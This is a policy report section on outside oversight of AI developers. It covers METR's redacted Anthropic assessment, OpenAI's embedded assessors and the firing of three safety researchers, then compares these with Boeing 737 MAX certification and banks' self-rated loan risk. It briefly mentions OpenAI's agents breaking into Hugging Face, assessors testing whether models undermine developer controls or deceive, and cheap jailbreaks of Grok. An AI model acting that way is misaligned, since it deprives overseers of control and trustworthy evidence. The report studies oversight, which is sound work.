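METR's next major report on Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It did not redact METR's main conclusions about risk, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help competitors develop AI faster.

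METR disclosed the redactions and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for the job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

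Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the promise not to veto reports addresses part of the objection. METR also has its own funding, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But access is still voluntary, so a company that invited evaluators in can decide not to invite them again. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

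### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI began setting out what it wanted from assessors in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company named four areas for them to examine and seven principles to follow, one of which gives it time to fix problems before they publish. In November it announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes several of their terms:

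| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, and two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
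| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication. The company can ask for delays and for the redaction of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo Research says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

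Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the company had switched off its monitoring for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

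Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in the most detail. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce can publish a list of the requests OpenAI refused. It will also record its working conditions for readers, using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

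Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is allowed to publish results only about released models. This restriction is serious because the main reason to work inside a developer is to find dangers that arise before release.

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

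Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers have similar concerns about the programme. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which requires outside auditors but doesn't specify how much access they must have.

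### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, while the terms were still being negotiated, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan, the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

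OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. By his account, he replied that talking to METR was his job and received no further explanation.

Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

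Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something that OpenAI's policies prohibited. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing what he sent and what the policies said, and OpenAI has published neither.

The dismissals could weaken outside assessments even if they were justified. An evaluator who spends six weeks in a company of thousands depends on employees to explain the records and suggest which ones to ask for. The three researchers warned that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations are safe may answer an evaluator's questions narrowly, and the evaluator may never learn which records to request.

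### Deep access or freedom to publish

With little more than ordinary access to four commercial models, FAR.AI showed that Grok was cheap to break, and it could name the companies and publish its figures. Its testers would have had no way to discover that OpenAI's agents were breaking into Hugging Face. METR can study intermediate versions of a model and records of its behavior in training, so it has a much better chance of noticing such a problem early, but it may be unable to show the public the evidence.

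Developers also have some control over outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful answers from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. A developer could therefore close the account of a researcher whose results it disliked.

A company can protect its trade secrets and still let someone else see the full evidence. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI's safety work. The committee can question executives, but it is part of the organisation being assessed. If CAISI or New York's AI office received the same document, officials could check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or concealed a danger.

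## Manufacturer and bank ratings in aviation and finance

METR's researchers enter Anthropic as outsiders, whereas the American aviation regulator has long authorised some of a manufacturer's own employees to approve its designs. Bank regulators did something similar in the 2000s, when they let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans and based capital requirements on the estimates. Both systems gave officials expertise they lacked, but both also produced risk ratings that were too low.

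### How Boeing employees came to approve Boeing designs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American-made aircraft before it can enter service. The manufacturer shows that the design meets the rules, and the FAA confirms it. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this confirmation, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years. Under the current system, a manufacturer sets up a unit of employees who inspect, test and approve on the FAA's behalf. Unlike FINRA's inspectors, who work for FINRA, these employees work for the manufacturer.

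The FAA was supposed to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and keep the review of new or critical ones. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

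The FAA had few people to do the work itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 staff, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office covered five families of aircraft. These figures come from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel found that the FAA at first kept the safety documents for a flight-control function called MCAS, then delegated those too.

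### How MCAS got its hazard rating

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward and higher, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly reported a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS did it again five seconds later.

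Aircraft makers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how reliable the system has to be. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload. That rating did not require a second sensor.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, examined how Boeing had reached the rating. In the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019), it describes tests in which pilots sat in a simulator while the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. Boeing relied on four assumptions about how pilots would respond:

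- They would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing's simulator tests left out the cause of the failure, a faulty sensor. The fault would also make the control column shake, which is normally a stall warning, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing tested whether pilots could handle a moving stabiliser, but not whether they would notice it among several other alarms.

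The assumed pilot response times were also doubtful. FAA guidance often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the response times. The guidance was for test pilots, who know which fault is coming, and the three-second figure dated from when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

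Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that Boeing never told the FAA and that no rule required it to.

Boeing rated a more severe case "hazardous", which meant it had to show that the chance of failure was no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the system's chance of failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in the relevant part of its flight range. The system itself then needed a failure probability of only one in 10,000. The panel noted that this was not the industry's standard method, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

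### Changes that did not change the rating

MCAS originally worked only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, had pilots try it again in the simulator and kept the same rating. But Boeing did not update the written safety assessment, which still described an earlier version of the software when the FAA certified the plane.

Some Boeing engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015, one who was also authorised to act for the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS wrongly. The following June, a test pilot found that MCAS kept counteracting his inputs, and the same engineer recommended investigating. Participants at a meeting that month decided that neither problem required a redesign. Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to manage with well-understood techniques.

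Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid attention, because it was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted to limit costs and delays. In 2013 an employee recorded the concern that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing's lawyers reply that the company repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA as new. The panel's findings partly reconcile the two accounts. Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but the information was scattered among documents and teams, and the certification papers didn't convey how the system worked.

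On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157.

The Lion Air plane had the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use, and they landed safely. So pilots could respond as Boeing had assumed, but Boeing's rating depended on ordinary two-person crews doing so reliably.

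### What the investigations concluded

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts. It recommended that the FAA develop better methods for checking such assumptions and require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure might cause. It was concerned that other aircraft makers had relied on similar assumptions.

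*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process was weak. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's delegates were not independent enough. In 2026 the inspector general still listed two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. One was to update the rule that required the 737 MAX to meet current standards only in some respects because it was a version of a plane first certified in 1967.

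The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure went further and blamed "regulatory capture". They cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure". The best evidence for capture is that FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing in two other design disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. With MCAS, the FAA mostly lacked the information to judge independently. Having only 24 engineers for five aircraft families contributed to that, and capture may have too.

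Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, even after the crashes, Boeing inappropriately tried to influence how the FAA measured pilots' reactions in simulator tests of an MCAS failure. The FAA was then deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which took effect on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new design feature before delegating approval of that feature. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA also approves the individual employees who act for it, and the act penalises supervisors who interfere with them.

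### What delegation achieved

Congress had good reasons to keep delegation. American airlines flew about 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death. In the two decades before the Lion Air crash, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 per cent. Manufacturers' employees did most of the certification work during much of that time. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

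That record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not how much delegation improved safety, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays adequately involved. It also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have made the design safer.

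### How banks rated their own loans

A bank's capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of almost every loan to a company, whether the borrower was a stable utility or a struggling start-up. This encouraged banks to make riskier loans, which paid more interest but needed no more capital.

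The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published Basel II in 2004 to make the requirement depend on risk. A bank could use a standard table of risk weights or, with its supervisor's permission, its own estimates. In the simpler version of the second approach, the bank estimated only the probability that each borrower would default within a year (PD). The committee fixed the rest of the formula:

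K = LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD] × m

K is the capital required as a share of the loan. LGD is the share of the loan a bank loses if the borrower defaults, usually 45 per cent for an unsecured loan. R measures how closely borrowers' financial conditions are correlated, N is the cumulative normal distribution and m adjusts for the length of the loan. The first term inside the square brackets estimates how many loans would default in a year so bad that it happens once in a thousand years. The formula then subtracts the defaults expected in an average year, which banks should cover in other ways.

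The results below are for €100 million of loans to large companies, lasting two and a half years on average. They exclude the 6 per cent that Basel II added to the total.

| Bank's estimate of yearly defaults | Defaults in a very bad year | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.0% | €9.2 million |
| 1% | 14.0% | €7.4 million |
| 0.5% | 9.8% | €5.6 million |
| 0.25% | 6.4% | €4.0 million |

A bank that lowered its estimate from 1 to 0.5 per cent would need about a quarter less capital. The €7.4 million that had supported €100 million of loans could then support about €133 million, even though the borrowers were no safer.

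Supervisors had some protection against this. They approved each model, required several years of data and expected banks to use the same estimates in their own lending decisions. But a large bank might have dozens of models, and its staff knew far more about them than the supervisors did.

### The study of German loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig (European Central Bank working paper, 2016; Journal of Finance, 2022), tested whether banks' estimates were accurate. German banks that adopted internal models from 2007 moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time each bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard table. The researchers could compare the two groups within a bank, as well as different banks' loans to the same company.

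The 2016 version found that banks' estimates under the new system were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. According to the table above, a bank that estimated a default rate of 1 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent would hold €7.4 million in capital instead of €9.2 million. Loans made under the internal models defaulted more often and caused larger losses than other loans, yet banks had to hold less capital against them.

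The financial crisis of 2008 also affected the loans under the standard table, which counts against the innocent explanation that the models relied on data from calm years and the crisis then caught everyone out. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than they officially estimated. The 2022 version adds that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain.

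Large banks also gained an advantage over small ones because they could afford to build models. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded their lending by taking business from banks that still used the standard table. This resembles raising rivals' costs, except that the rule lowered the large banks' costs instead.

The study covers one country, and it does not show that internal models were useless. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared risk calculations by banks around the world and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation to real differences in what the banks owned. Some of the rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors. When 32 large banks rated the same hypothetical loans, their ratings differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by two percentage points from a benchmark of 10 per cent.

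In December 2017 the committee limited how much a bank could gain from using its own models. Once the limit is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. The European Union began phasing it in from 2025. If the standard capital requirement for a bank's loans is €8 million, the minimum is €5.8 million, and a bank already at that minimum cannot reduce its requirement by lowering its default estimate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent. A bank whose requirement is above the minimum can still reduce it by understating risk, and a bank with unusually safe loans must hold more capital than it needs.

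### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The MCAS rating resembles a score for capability gain on Anthropic's jailbreak scale, because in both cases an early judgment by the company determines how much further anyone looks. A "major" rating meant that MCAS did not need a second sensor, and a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. The MCAS rating also depended on an assumption about how pilots would react, and the capability score depends on one about what other tools can do. Outsiders may not see these assumptions. Boeing's safety assessment fell behind the software during a certification project that lasted almost five years. AI developers release new models every few months, so their assessments could go out of date sooner.

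Banks' default estimates are easier to check than frontier AI risk ratings. If a bank gives each of 10,000 loans a 0.5 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, about 50 should default. If 150 do, the estimate was probably too low. Nobody can test a developer's estimate of catastrophic risk this way, because there is no long series of AI catastrophes to count. Jailbreak ratings are easier to check than estimates of catastrophic risk. Reviewers could record what they expected attackers to gain from each technique and compare that with what attackers did with it, though nobody can monitor private copies of open-weight models.

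Serious aviation failures are rare, as AI catastrophes may be, but aviation investigators usually find the cause. Flight recorders showed what MCAS had done, and agencies independent of Boeing studied the data. AI developers hold most of the records of their own models' behaviour. But outsiders can test a commercial AI model much more easily than an airliner. FAR.AI broke Grok's safeguards cheaply from outside, while very few people outside Boeing and the FAA could have tested MCAS with a faulty sensor before the first crash.

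The FAA had the power to ground every 737 MAX in the United States and used it three days after the second crash. Bank supervisors can reject a bank's model or require the bank to hold more capital. CAISI has no comparable powers over AI developers, so Lutnick had to use export controls to stop Fable 5. But legal power does not guarantee firm enforcement. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if the company broke the agreement. Boeing's gross profits had exceeded $80 billion over roughly the period of the violations.

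The older cases probably understate the problem in one respect. Boeing and the German banks supplied ratings and estimates, but public bodies wrote the rules that used them. Anthropic and its partners are both writing the jailbreak scale and scoring their own products on it. The stakes are lower for now because the scale is voluntary.

Some of the remedies could still work for AI. CAISI could follow the 2020 aviation act and check a developer's comparison with other tools before accepting its jailbreak ratings. A rule modeled on the Basel limit could stop developers from using their own judgment to set a rating more than one level below a standard score. But bank supervisors already had a public table of risk weights to calculate their minimum from. Nobody has yet published an equivalent for AI models, so someone independent of the developers would have to write one first.
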